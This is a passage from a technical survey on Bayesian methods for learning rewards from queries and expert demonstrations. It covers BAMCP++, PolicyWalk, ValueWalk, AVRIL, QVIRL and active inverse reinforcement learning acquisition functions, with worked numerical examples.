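| 25 random environments | – | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, N = 4 | 30 | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
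| Late Fork, N = 4 | 50 | 45.2 | 46.3 | 41.7 |
| Late Fork, N = 5 | 50 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early Fork, N = 5 | 30 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork, N = 5 | 50 | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

In the random environments, which had five states and three actions, BAMCP++ earned more than first-N without making more queries, which suggests that it chose better queries. Its returns also varied less, with a standard deviation of 8.8 compared with 16. But the researchers had tuned both algorithms on environments of this kind, and BAMCP++ had the correct prior for them. They tuned the mind-changing heuristic separately for each row of the table because it did so badly with fixed settings.

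BAMCP++ did worst on Early Fork with 50 episodes, which Schulze and Evans attribute to the size of the search tree. Fifty episodes of five steps make a planning horizon of 250 steps, but the agent still ran 200,000 simulations per decision. Even if the agent knew all the transitions, one episode would allow 486 different histories of actions and observed rewards, and two would allow 236,196, so the search could not build a complete tree for even the first two episodes. A hundred times as many simulations would extend a complete tree by less than one episode, so faster computers alone help little.

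The length of the horizon is probably not the whole explanation. In Late Fork with N = 5, 50 episodes of six steps each take 300 steps, yet BAMCP++ finished only 1.7 behind first-N. A single query at the fork can change the policy in Late Fork, whereas ten rewards matter in Early Fork, and the simulated agent may have to query several before the results change its choice. First-N makes those queries without having to discover their value.

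### Belief-space planning since 2018

Later research has mostly turned to agents that give up reward to observe the state. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, list four works on hidden rewards, of which only Schulze and Evans's plans by tree search. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a belief about both rewards and transitions, but it learns offline from data already collected, so its agent has no queries to make.

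#### Crediting information when it arrives

The rollout problem comes from the delay between gathering information and benefiting from it. *Knowledge Is Reward* (Ambrogioni, 2021) removes this delay by rewarding the agent for information immediately. The method estimates the reward the agent would receive if it stopped learning, drew one environment from its belief and followed the best policy for that environment. When an observation raises this estimate, the agent receives the increase as an extra reward.

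One of his tests is a T-shaped maze. One arm gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives −7, and a cue at the far end of the maze shows which is which. An agent that guesses gets −3 per step on average, while one that has seen the cue gets 1, so seeing the cue brings a credit of about 4 for each step the agent could spend in an arm.

That overstates the benefit, because an uninformed agent could stay out of both arms and earn 0. The overstatement does not change which policy is best, because the credits are differences between successive estimates. Over an episode they cancel out except for the initial estimate, which is the same for every policy.

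Ordinary Q-learning on beliefs learned to approach the arms but stop short of them, and earned a total reward of zero. Ambrogioni's method learned to visit the cue first in most of 15 runs. He also tested it on grids where a central cell held a map of the rewards. His method earned 15.3 on a 7 × 7 grid, where the next-best method earned 10.4, but on a 3 × 3 grid its lead was only 10.8 to 10.4. In these tests, the agent takes a detour to get information instead of paying a fee, and all the beliefs have simple update rules. The method could include a query cost in the immediate reward, but Ambrogioni did not test this.

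#### Paying to see the state

*To Measure or Not* (2025), on measurements in crop management, credits Nam, Fleming and Brunskill (2021) with formalising the problem of an agent that incurs a cost to observe its full state. It criticises a related line of work for giving every measurement the same cost, even for different quantities such as heart rate and glucose level.

In *Online Planning in POMDPs with State-Requests*, Avalos, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) study tree search for an agent that knows the environment but incurs a penalty whenever it requests its exact state. Each request makes the tree branch once for every state the agent might be in. Their algorithm, AEMS-SR, limits this growth by turning the tree into a graph. Once the agent knows its state, how it got there no longer matters, so every request that reveals the same state can lead to the same node.

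In one test by Avalos and colleagues, a robot delivers packages that appear at the end of one of several corridors, and each request subtracts 0.1 from its reward. POMCP, the earlier planner from which BAMCP takes root sampling, left the room immediately without making a request or delivering anything. With three corridors and half a second per decision, AEMS-SR had a return of 2.49, compared with 0.97 for POMCP. With seven corridors, AEMS-SR also left immediately unless it was allowed to keep improving its estimates of each state's value as it planned. With that change, its return was 2.14 with seven corridors but fell to 2.11 with three.

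The graph is hard to adapt to reward queries. A state request removes all uncertainty about the state, so requests can lead to at most as many nodes as there are states. But a noisy reward only shifts the agent's belief, and the number of possible beliefs grows with each query.

#### Measurements that do harm

Gao and colleagues point out another difference between observing rewards and observing states. As an agent's estimates of fixed rewards improve, its probability of accepting a penalty to see them falls to zero. But the state changes at random, so an agent may have to keep accepting a penalty to see it, even when it knows the environment perfectly.

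They also consider measurements with delayed drawbacks, using the example of HeartSteps, a mobile health programme that encourages people to be active. Each day, the agent decides whether to send a survey about the user's commitment and whether to suggest a walk. Too many surveys reduce the user's engagement, which makes later suggestions less effective.

The value of a survey then combines the immediate gain from a better-informed decision with the survey's effect on engagement. Suppose a suggestion is worth 1 if the user is committed and −1 if not, both equally likely, and sending nothing is worth 0. Without a survey, the agent can expect 0 whatever it does. If a survey reveals whether the user is committed, the agent sends the suggestion only to a committed user and can expect 0.5. The immediate gain can never be negative, but a loss of engagement can outweigh it.

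Gao and colleagues' agent represents its belief about the hidden state with weighted samples and, instead of searching a tree, learns Q-values that depend on this belief. It draws one set of Q-values from a posterior and acts on it. This is a form of posterior sampling, but the agent can choose to measure because the Q-values take its belief into account. To estimate the value of a survey, it averages over the possible answers and assumes the best action after each.

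Tests of the new method used 42 simulated users built from real participants' data. When surveys did no harm, an agent that always sent one did best, and the new method did almost as well. When surveys did some harm and the right suggestion clearly depended on the user's commitment, the new method did best in some of the tests. When commitment hardly affected the right suggestion, an agent that never sent a survey did better than the new method because it did not have to spend time learning that surveys were harmful.

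## Inferring a reward from demonstrations, and what it costs to compute

An expert's demonstration records the states the expert passed through and the actions the expert took there, but not the rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers which rewards could have produced this behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir gave the problem a Bayesian form in 2007, in which the agent starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it on the demonstrations, usually with the transitions already known. The agent has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it considers, so learning from a demonstration takes far more computation than learning from an observed reward of 0 or 1, which only requires adding 1 to a count.

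### How likely a demonstration is under a given reward

Bayes' rule needs the probability that the expert would have acted this way under each possible reward function R. Ramachandran and Amir assume a Boltzmann-rational expert, who takes action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)).

Q\*(s, a) is the best policy's Q-value under R, and the sum runs over the actions a′ available in s. The number β measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. At β = 0 the expert acts at random. If one of two actions has a Q-value 1 higher than the other, the expert takes it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5.

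The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of these probabilities over all steps. Known transition probabilities contribute the same factor for every R, so they cancel in the posterior.

This example uses a chain of three rooms. In rooms 1 and 2, the expert can either leave, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or move on to the next room for a reward of 0. Room 3 gives a reward r and ends the episode. The agent knows everything except r, and its prior gives r = 0 and r = 2 equal probability. Here γ = 0.9 and β = 2, and the agent sees the expert move on twice.

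| | r = 0 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of moving on from room 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q-value of moving on from room 1 | 0.9 | 1.62 |
| Probability of moving on from room 2 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Probability of moving on from room 1 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Likelihood of the demonstration | 0.054 | 0.645 |

The posterior probability of r = 2 is 0.645 / (0.645 + 0.054), or 0.92. The agent has to solve the chain backwards from the last room to fill in each column.

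### The sampler and its planning problems

Two columns are enough here, but ten unknown rewards with ten possible values each would need ten billion. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, visits only some of the possibilities. It is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, a random walk through reward functions that in the long run spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step of the walk has four parts:

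1. Propose a new reward function by slightly changing the current one. PolicyWalk moves to a neighbouring point on a grid of reward values.
2. Solve the planning problem for the proposed reward function to get its Q-values.
3. Multiply the prior probability of the proposal by its likelihood, and divide by the same product for the current reward function.
4. Move to the proposal if this ratio is at least 1. Otherwise, move with probability equal to the ratio and stay put the rest of the time. Record the current position as a sample.

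In the three-room chain, suppose the walk always proposes the other value of r. The ratio for moving from r = 0 to r = 2 is 12, so the walk always accepts that move. It accepts the reverse move one time in 12 on average. It therefore spends an average of 12 steps at r = 2 for every step at r = 0, so the fraction of steps at r = 2 is 12/13, which is again 0.92.

Nearly all the computation is in the second part, which the algorithm has to do even for proposals it then rejects. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) drew a million PolicyWalk samples on a 3 × 3 grid, which meant solving about a million planning problems to learn nine rewards from 50 demonstrated steps. They needed so many samples because successive ones are much alike. A small change leaves the reward function almost the same, and a large one usually produces an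 improbable reward function, which the algorithm rejects.

On a 3 × 3 grid, each planning problem takes a fraction of a second. In larger environments, according to *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021), the agent has to train a neural network to estimate the Q-values, which takes minutes even for simple control tasks. At five minutes each, 10,000 proposals would take about 35 days, and proposals within a single walk can't be run in parallel because each one starts from the current position. The paper lists two more limits of the 2007 method. The method models the reward as a weighted sum of features that somebody has to design, and its guarantee on how soon the samples become representative applies only to finite state spaces and weakens with the square of the number of states.

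### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

All this sampling would be wasteful if demonstrations singled out one reward function, but even an unlimited number of them does not. The expert's choices depend only on differences between Q-values in the same state. Adding a number h(s) to every Q-value in state s therefore leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. The rewards that produce the new Q-values are

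R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + h(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′).

In the chain with r = 2, let h be 1 in room 2 and 0 elsewhere. Leaving room 2 now gives a reward of 2, moving on from it gives 1, and entering it from room 1 gives −0.9. The expert acts as before. On a grid with nine states and four actions, a reward function that depends on both state and action has 36 dimensions. Demonstrations can determine at most 27 of them, because h can take any value in each of the nine states.

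The original and shifted rewards lead to the same best policy as long as the transitions stay the same. If moving on from room 1 led straight to room 3 instead, it would be worth 1.8 under the original rewards, and the agent should do it. Under the shifted rewards it would be worth only 0.9, and the agent should leave for a reward of 1. No number of demonstrations in the original chain could distinguish the two sets of rewards, but a single observation of the reward for moving on from room 1 could if the noise is small, because that reward is 0 in the original set and −0.9 in the shifted one.

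Demonstrations that cover only part of the environment leave more uncertainty about the reward. On their 3 × 3 grid, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues found that the expert's route to the terminal corner was consistent with either a positive or a mildly negative reward there. An expert might head for that corner because its reward is high or because staying anywhere else is worse. In the posterior samples, the corner's reward was negative only when other rewards were negative too.

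Non-Bayesian methods resolve the ambiguity by choosing one reward function by a fixed criterion, such as the widest margin between the expert's behaviour and the alternatives. Chan and van der Schaar object that this can discard the true reward. A Bayesian method keeps all the candidates and weights them, but when two candidates explain the demonstrations equally well, their relative weights depend only on the prior. Suppose the agent knows none of the five rewards in the chain and has an independent standard normal prior on each. The original rewards then have 11 times the prior density of the shifted ones, because they are smaller overall, and the ratio is still 11 after a million demonstrations. The true reward function may not have the highest density either. Among shifts in room 2, this prior gives the highest density to h = −0.36 rather than to the true rewards at h = 0.

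### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but going from Q-values to rewards takes a single step:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

ValueWalk, the algorithm that Bajgar, Abate and colleagues introduce, runs its random walk through Q-values because rewards can be calculated directly from them. For example, if a proposed set of Q-values gives 1.62 for moving on from room 1 and 1.8 for the best action in room 2, the reward for the first move must be 1.62 − 0.9 × 1.8 = 0. The algorithm computes the likelihood from the proposed Q-values and evaluates the prior on the rewards derived from them. A correction factor accounts for the change of variables, although leaving it out made no significant difference in practice.

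Replacing the maximum over actions with a soft average also makes the calculation smooth, so ValueWalk can use the slope of the posterior to propose distant reward functions that are still probable, a technique known as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. To separate the effects of the two improvements, Bajgar and colleagues also tested PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The table shows how many seconds each version took per effective sample, a measure that gives similar samples less weight.

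| Algorithm | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with slope-following proposals | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk would take 68 hours to produce 1,000 effective samples, while ValueWalk would take 13 minutes. Better proposals make ValueWalk 13 times faster, and avoiding planning makes it a further 24 times faster. On the 3 × 3 grid, the two algorithms' posterior samples did not differ significantly in a statistical test.

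ValueWalk loses some of this accuracy with continuous states, because it represents the Q-values with an adjustable function and, in the experiments, replaced the average over next states with the one next state in the data. Bajgar and colleagues tested this version on simulated tasks of balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. It came close to the expert's performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, the method it was meant to improve on. But training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

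### Fitting a simple distribution

AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar introduced in 2021, uses variational inference instead of sampling. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and adjusts the parameters to find the member closest to the posterior. AVRIL gives each reward a normal distribution, whose mean and variance come from a neural network. A second network estimates a single set of Q-values. The algorithm trains both networks together to make the demonstrated actions likely, keep the reward distribution near the prior, and keep the rewards implied by the Q-values probable under that distribution. A weight λ sets the strength of this last requirement.

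AVRIL trains in only minutes because it has no inner planning problem to solve. It relies on an approximation that Chan and van der Schaar themselves call "theoretically suspect". Each reward function has its own Q-values, so one set cannot represent a whole distribution of rewards. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), which adapts AVRIL to language models, raises the related problem that AVRIL's reward keeps changing while the Q-values are being fitted, whereas an ordinary algorithm fits them to a fixed reward.

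Chan and van der Schaar's main test used hospital records of patients in intensive care. AVRIL learned to predict when doctors would put patients on a ventilator or give antibiotics, and its predictions were more accurate than those of the competing methods. Nobody knows the doctors' true reward function, so this test could not check the posterior over rewards. On a small grid where the true rewards were known, AVRIL's uncertainty was greatest for the states the expert seldom visited, as it should be. This result does not show whether the amount of uncertainty was right.

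Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that AVRIL's reward distribution is far too narrow. With only one set of Q-values, the equation above implies only one reward for each state and action, so there is little to make the distribution wide. On a 3 × 3 grid where the standard deviations should have been between 40 and 64, AVRIL with λ = 0.2 gave values below 0.2 in five of the nine states. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to almost zero in eight states, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior. The original AVRIL paper gives no advice on choosing λ.

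### Keeping the uncertainty about Q-values

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues propose QVIRL, which applies variational inference to the Q-values and derives rewards from them. A neural network gives each Q-value a mean and a standard deviation, and a kernel gives the correlations between Q-values. The correlations matter because demonstrations provide information only about differences between Q-values, which can be estimated well even when the values themselves are uncertain.

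One of the method's two approximations is for the highest Q-value in the next state, which is needed to derive a reward. The maximum of several normal variables is not normal, so QVIRL uses Clark's 1961 method, which computes the mean and variance of the maximum of two normal variables, treats the result as normal, and repeats this for each further action. A cruder version uses the Q-value with the highest mean. If two actions have independent standard normal Q-values, their maximum averages 0.56, but the cruder version would estimate it as 0. With γ = 0.9, the inferred reward for an action that leads to this state would then be about 0.5 too high.

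QVIRL's other approximation is in the likelihood, which it has to average over its uncertainty about the Q-values. This average has no exact formula, so QVIRL shrinks the differences between Q-values, and shrinks them more when they are more uncertain. For example, with β = 2 and a mean difference of 1 between the Q-values of two actions, the better action has probability 0.88 if the difference is certain and about 0.75 if it has a variance of 2.

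Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, each with five demonstrations of up to five steps. They used ValueWalk as the reference because it samples from the true posterior. A well-calibrated 90% interval contains the true reward 90% of the time. Returns in the table are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. Each method is scored on the policy that is optimal for its mean rewards.

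| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Return of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

The developers of a rival method ran the test, but they took steps to make it fair to AVRIL, including a version that uses the known transitions and choosing λ on separate grids. AVRIL can also imitate well despite its weak reward estimates. On the spacecraft task and a simulated motorway, all the methods reached expert performance given enough demonstrations, although QVIRL needed fewer.

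QVIRL's posterior is less reliable at its extremes. On the worst 10% of plausible reward functions, QVIRL's cautious policies earned 49.7 and ValueWalk's earned 62.1. QVIRL's uncertainty estimate can still change a decision. In a small example, an agent can cut through a tile whose reward it does not know or take a longer route. The shortcut has an expected value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so an agent that uses the mean takes the shortcut. A cautious agent subtracts two standard deviations from the unknown reward, which lowers the shortcut's value to 2.7, so it takes the detour.

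Training QVIRL took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core for the grids, spacecraft and motorway. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw screen images, which Bajgar and colleagues describe as a first for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Training on a graphics processor took about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders. QVIRL scored 19.7 and 701, slightly below the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that estimates a single set of Q-values. But the Atari tests measured only scores and action predictions, so the evidence that QVIRL's intervals for the rewards are accurate comes only from small grids.

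Like the other methods, QVIRL needs the designer to supply β. Bajgar and colleagues trained it with both correct and incorrect values and found that slightly underestimating the expert's rationality was safer than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, underestimating β gave the best results.

### When the demonstrations come from several experts

The methods above assume one expert with one reward function. If two experts want different things, fitting a single reward function to both produces an average that may describe neither. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses a Dirichlet process prior, which does not fix the number of reward functions in advance. The sampler alternates between assigning demonstrations to groups and updating each group's reward function. It assigns each demonstration to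 an existing group or a new one, favouring groups that are large and whose reward functions explain the demonstration well. It then proposes a small change to each group's reward function and accepts or rejects it as PolicyWalk would.

Planning again takes the most computation. With 20 demonstrations and two groups, each round of updates needs Q-values for about 22 new reward functions, so 500 rounds require solving about 11,000 planning problems. Each problem takes 100 passes over a 10 × 10 grid. The run took 134 seconds and assigned every demonstration to the correct expert.

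Katupilla and Lakshminath then divided the demonstrations among several processors, which lets the computer solve many planning problems at once but does not reduce their number. Eight processors cut the time for 100 rounds from 41 seconds to 8.6, but sorting accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.14, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Each processor adjusts its reward functions separately, and the program that merges the results treats two reward functions as different if any entry differs by more than a millionth, so one group turns into several. The estimated rewards remained about as accurate as before, and Katupilla and Lakshminath expect that updating all the rewards on one processor would fix the sorting.

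With three experts, the sampler found the right number of groups but scored only 0.58. One expert was supposed to seek blue objects and avoid red ones, but the grid happened to contain no blue objects, so its demonstrations could show only the avoidance of red, which overlapped with another expert's behaviour.

### Waiting for the posterior between queries

An agent that chooses its demonstrations one at a time must update its posterior after each one. In their 2025 experiments on active learning, Bajgar and colleagues ran the sampler from scratch at every step, using all the demonstrations collected so far. On a single processor thread, this took about 5 seconds for 300 samples on a 6 × 6 grid with three unknown rewards, and about 5 minutes for 1,100 samples on a 10 × 10 grid with a separate reward in every state. Scoring the possible queries took negligible time by comparison. At that rate,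 a run of 150 queries on the larger grid lasts over 12 hours, and an expert would wait 5 minutes between demonstrations.

A faster approximation helps only if its uncertainty estimates are good enough to show where another demonstration is needed. The 2025 experiments also included AVRIL's kind of variational inference, but its uncertainty estimates were unreliable for this purpose. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues later measured the effect on random grids, using the same rule to choose up to 30 queries for each method. QVIRL learned almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 queries. On the spacecraft task, where ValueWalk was too slow to use as a reference, QVIRL chose each starting state from 100 candidates and received ten steps of expert behaviour. It did much better with either of two scoring rules than with random choices, the only baseline in that test.

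## Choosing which situations an expert should demonstrate

An agent with a posterior over rewards can choose the state where the next demonstration starts. It may ask for an action label, which is the expert's choice of action in that state alone, or for a longer demonstration from that state. An acquisition function scores each possible starting state, and the agent queries the one with the best score.

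The most direct way to score a state is by how much querying the expert there is expected to reduce the regret of the apprentice policy, the policy the agent will follow once it stops learning. Bajgar and colleagues say this takes too much computation to be practical, because the agent has to update its posterior and find a new policy for every answer the expert might give. A 10 × 10 grid with five actions has 500 combinations of state and answer. Their sampler needed 5 minutes per update on such a grid, so choosing one query would take about 42 hours. The rules below instead score every state with the posterior samples the agent already has.

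### Entropy of the expert's policy

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) introduced active inverse reinforcement learning with a rule that asks where the agent is least sure how the expert behaves. Each possible reward function implies a probability π(a | s) that the expert takes action a in state s, so the posterior over rewards gives a distribution over that probability. The score is

score(s) = (1/|A|) Σ H(π(a | s)),

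where the sum runs over the |A| actions and H is the entropy of the distribution. Entropy is Σ p log(1/p) over the possible values. It is 0 when one value is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely.

An agent can know which action is best without knowing how strongly the expert prefers it. Bajgar and colleagues show this in an example with two states, two actions and β = 2. In s₁, the first action gives a reward of 5 or 7 with equal probability and the second gives 1. In s₀, each action independently gives 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1.

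In s₁, the expert takes the first action with probability 0.9997 if its reward is 5 and 0.999994 if it is 7. These are two equally likely policies, so the score is 1.0. In s₀, the expert is indifferent with probability 0.82 and prefers one action or the other with probability 0.09 each. The score is

0.82 log₂(1/0.82) + 2 × 0.09 log₂(1/0.09) = 0.860.

The agent therefore requests a label in s₁, where the best action is already clear. One label there would also reveal almost nothing about the reward, because the expert takes the first action nearly every time in both cases. A label in s₀ would cut the apprentice's expected loss there from 0.09 to 0.02. The score measures the agent's uncertainty, which can be very different from how much a label would reduce that uncertainty.

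These scores count 0.9997 and 0.999994 as different policies. In practice the rule sorts probabilities into buckets, and Bajgar and colleagues used ten in their experiments. Both values then fall into the top bucket, so s₁ scores 0 and the agent correctly asks in s₀. But buckets don't remove the flaw when the rewards are closer together. If the first action in s₁ is known to be better by either 0.5 or 1, the expert takes it with probability 0.73 or 0.88. Those values fall into different buckets, so s₁ scores 1.0 again.

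### Generalized binary search

A rule can avoid this by asking only which action is best. Melo and Lopes, in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), start from a finite list of candidate reward functions. For each candidate h, they set h(s, a) to 1 if action a is optimal in state s and to −1 otherwise. The agent asks in the state with the lowest value of

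W(s) = max Σ p(h) h(s, a),

where the maximum is over actions, the sum is over candidates, and p(h) is a candidate's current probability. If every candidate has a single optimal action in each state, W equals 2q − 1, where q is the probability of the most favoured action. A state where the candidates split 60 to 40 has W = 0.2, and one where they split 90 to 10 has W = 0.8. After the answer, the agent multiplies each candidate's probability by a large number such as 0.9 if the candidate agrees with the expert and by a small one such as 0.1 if it does not.

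Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by halving the list with each question, and the guarantee here has a similar form. The agent identifies the right candidate with probability above 1 − δ once it has made

t ≥ (1/λ) log(|H|/δ)

queries. |H| is the number of candidates, and λ depends on the expert's noise and on how evenly the available questions divide the candidates. Suppose there are two actions, the expert errs 10% of the time, and the agent cautiously assumes 20%. If the questions divide the candidates well, λ is about 0.094. For δ = 0.05, 500 candidates then need 99 queries and a million candidates need 180.

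The logarithmic bound depends on a structural condition, however. Any two states must be connected by a chain of groups of states in which only one candidate recommends different actions in each group and the next. This condition fails when the class of rewards is so rich that every policy is optimal for some reward. With 100 states and four actions, there are then 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies, about 10⁶⁰, and a label in one state carries no information about the others. Melo and Lopes conclude that the agent must then sample all the states sufficiently and that active learning can offer only a negligible improvement. Ties between optimal actions can also make the bound uninformative, so they describe a variant that stops once it is confident of at least one optimal action in every state.

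W also does not account for how much value a mistake would lose. If two actions differ in value by only 0.001, a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses between them almost at random, and the apprentice loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly. W can still rate the state as an excellent query, because the candidates can be evenly divided between the two actions.

In tests on random environments with ten states, Melo and Lopes gave the agent 500 candidate reward functions, always including the true one. Their rule recovered the expert's policy slightly more accurately than an entropy rule or an expected-gain rule, but the difference had little effect on the return. The expected-gain rule took many times more computation.

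The method can also combine demonstrations with observed rewards. When a person would rather state a reward than an action, the agent takes the state it was going to ask about and groups the candidate reward functions by which action is best under each. It then asks for the reward in whichever state best separates these groups. Asking for rewards works poorly when they are sparse, because after a few informative answers the remaining states have much the same reward under every candidate.

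### Value at risk of the apprentice's regret

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score a state by what the apprentice could lose from there. For each reward function R sampled from the posterior, the agent computes

Z(s) = V\*(s) − V(s),

where V\*(s) is the return of the best policy for R starting from s and V(s) is the apprentice's return under the same R. The apprentice follows the policy that is best for the most probable reward function. The agent sorts the losses for each state and takes a high quantile, usually the 95th percentile, which financial analysts call the value at risk. With 1,000 samples this is roughly the 950th smallest loss. The agent queries the state where it is highest.

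Under this rule, ActiveVaR, the agent stops requesting demonstrations once the highest value at risk is below a threshold, such as 5% of the best achievable return. A designer can interpret this threshold in terms of potential loss, which a threshold on entropy would not measure.

ActiveVaR also ignores unavoidable rewards. In Brown and colleagues' small example grid, every route from the right-hand edge crosses a blue feature of unknown value. The entropy rule made its second query beside the blue feature, while ActiveVaR queried beside a yellow one. The blue reward enters both V\*(s) and V(s), so it cancels in the loss, as the corridor rewards do in Late Fork.

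On 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the apprentice's loss faster than the entropy rule or random queries. In a grid with sparse rewards, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. Brown and colleagues also tried critiques, in which the robot shows its behaviour from the riskiest state and a person marks the good and bad parts. Critiques chosen by information gain were each more informative, but choosing one took 866 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

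The loss from a state includes the loss from later mistakes, so ActiveVaR can choose the wrong state for a demonstration. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two rooms. In the first room, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second room, where one action gives 10 and the other −10. The agent doesn't know which action is which in either room. With γ = 0.9, an apprentice that is wrong in both rooms loses 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the first room and 20 from the second, and each loss is likely enough to be the 95th percentile for its room. (Bajgar and colleagues give scores half as large, in the same order.) ActiveVaR therefore chooses the first room, even though the mistake made there accounts for only 4 of the 22.

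If the apprentice is equally likely to start in either room, its expected regret is 10.5. A reliable answer in the first room lowers this only to 9.5, while one in the second room lowers it to 1. Choosing the first room is not a serious mistake here, because its score then falls to 18 and ActiveVaR asks in the second room next. Bajgar and colleagues themselves call the rule a strong option.

A quantile also doesn't reflect the size of unlikely losses. If the apprentice has a 4% chance of being wrong in some state, the 95th percentile of its loss there is zero, whether the mistake would lead to a loss of 1 or 1,000.

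### Adding up action entropy along a demonstration

The rules so far ask for one action at a time. When decisions follow one another quickly, as in driving, it is more natural for a person to drive for a while in a simulator than to label hundreds of unrelated snapshots. Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a score for whole demonstrations in 2023. The agent predicts the expert's action in each state by averaging over its posterior, and scores a starting state s₀ by

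score(s₀) = E[Σ H(a | sₜ)],

the expected total entropy of those predictions along a demonstration that starts there.

This rule can stop all learning. Bajgar and colleagues built a 6 × 6 grid with a goal, three types of obstacle whose rewards the agent does not know, and a "jail" state with no exit. All five actions in the jail have the same result, so a Boltzmann-rational expert picks among them uniformly. The entropy of the expert's choice is therefore log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, the maximum for five actions, at every step of the demonstration. No other starting state can score higher, so the agent asks for a demonstration from the jail. That demonstration does not change the agent's posterior, so it asks for the same one forever.

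The entropy of a predicted action A has two parts:

H(A) = I(A; r) + E[H(A | r)].

The entropy of the action has two parts. The first is the mutual information I(A; r) between the action and the reward r, which is how much the action is expected to reveal about the reward. The second is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the reward exactly. In the jail, all of the entropy is of the second kind. A good acquisition function should count only the mutual information.

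### Information gain about the reward

Expected information gain does this. It is the expected fall in the entropy of some chosen unknown once the expert has answered. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the reward function as the unknown. For a demonstration τ from starting state s₀, the gain is

EIG(s₀) = E[log p(τ | r, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀)],

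averaged over rewards from the posterior and over the demonstrations each would produce. A demonstration contributes a lot if it is much more probable under the true reward than under the posterior as a whole. In the jail every reward function gives the same probabilities, so the difference is always zero.

The agent estimates the gain by nested Monte Carlo. It draws reward functions from the posterior and simulates several demonstrations from s₀ for each. It computes p(τ | r, s₀) by multiplying the probabilities of the expert's actions in τ, and p(τ | s₀) by averaging this product over the sampled reward functions. It can leave out the transition probabilities because they cancel in the ratio of the two. Because the average includes the reward function that produced the demonstration, an estimate from 100 reward functions cannot exceed log 100, or about 4.6 nats, even if the true gain is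 larger.

Simulating equally many demonstrations from every state wastes computation on clearly uninformative states. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues therefore add simulations one at a time, each from the state with the highest estimated gain plus three standard deviations. Equal allocation needed about twice the budget to learn as much.

The experiments also compared whole demonstrations with single labels. On a random 7 × 7 grid, a demonstration of n steps taught the agent more than one label but less than n separate labels. The better choice therefore depends on how much effort each takes the expert. On the grid with the jail, one label taught the agent nearly as much as a demonstration, because almost all the information came from a few states.

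This kind of information gain suits an agent whose aim is to learn the reward function itself.

### Information gain about mistakes

When an apprentice only needs a good policy, Bajgar and colleagues seek information about its mistakes instead of the reward. Regret is a poor target for this because the apprentice can know its regret exactly and still act badly. Suppose one action returns 0 and, of two others, one returns 50 and the other −100, but the apprentice doesn't know which. If it plays safe and takes the 0, its regret is certainly 50. There is then no information to gain about its regret, even though one answer from the expert could eliminate that regret.

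Their acquisition function, PAC-EIG, therefore compares the apprentice's action in each state with every alternative separately. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that under the agent's posterior the apprentice's regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The immediate regret relative to action a is max{0, Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, π(s))}, where π(s) is the apprentice's action. PAC-EIG labels it "correct" if it is zero, "approximately correct" if it is positive but below (1 − γ)ε, and "not correct" otherwise. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.01. The score is the expected information gain about the whole set of labels, E. The agent estimates it as follows:

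1. Draw M sets of Q-values from the posterior, and work out the labels Eᵢ that each set implies.
2. For each set, simulate a demonstration τᵢ from s₀ by a Boltzmann-rational expert with those Q-values.
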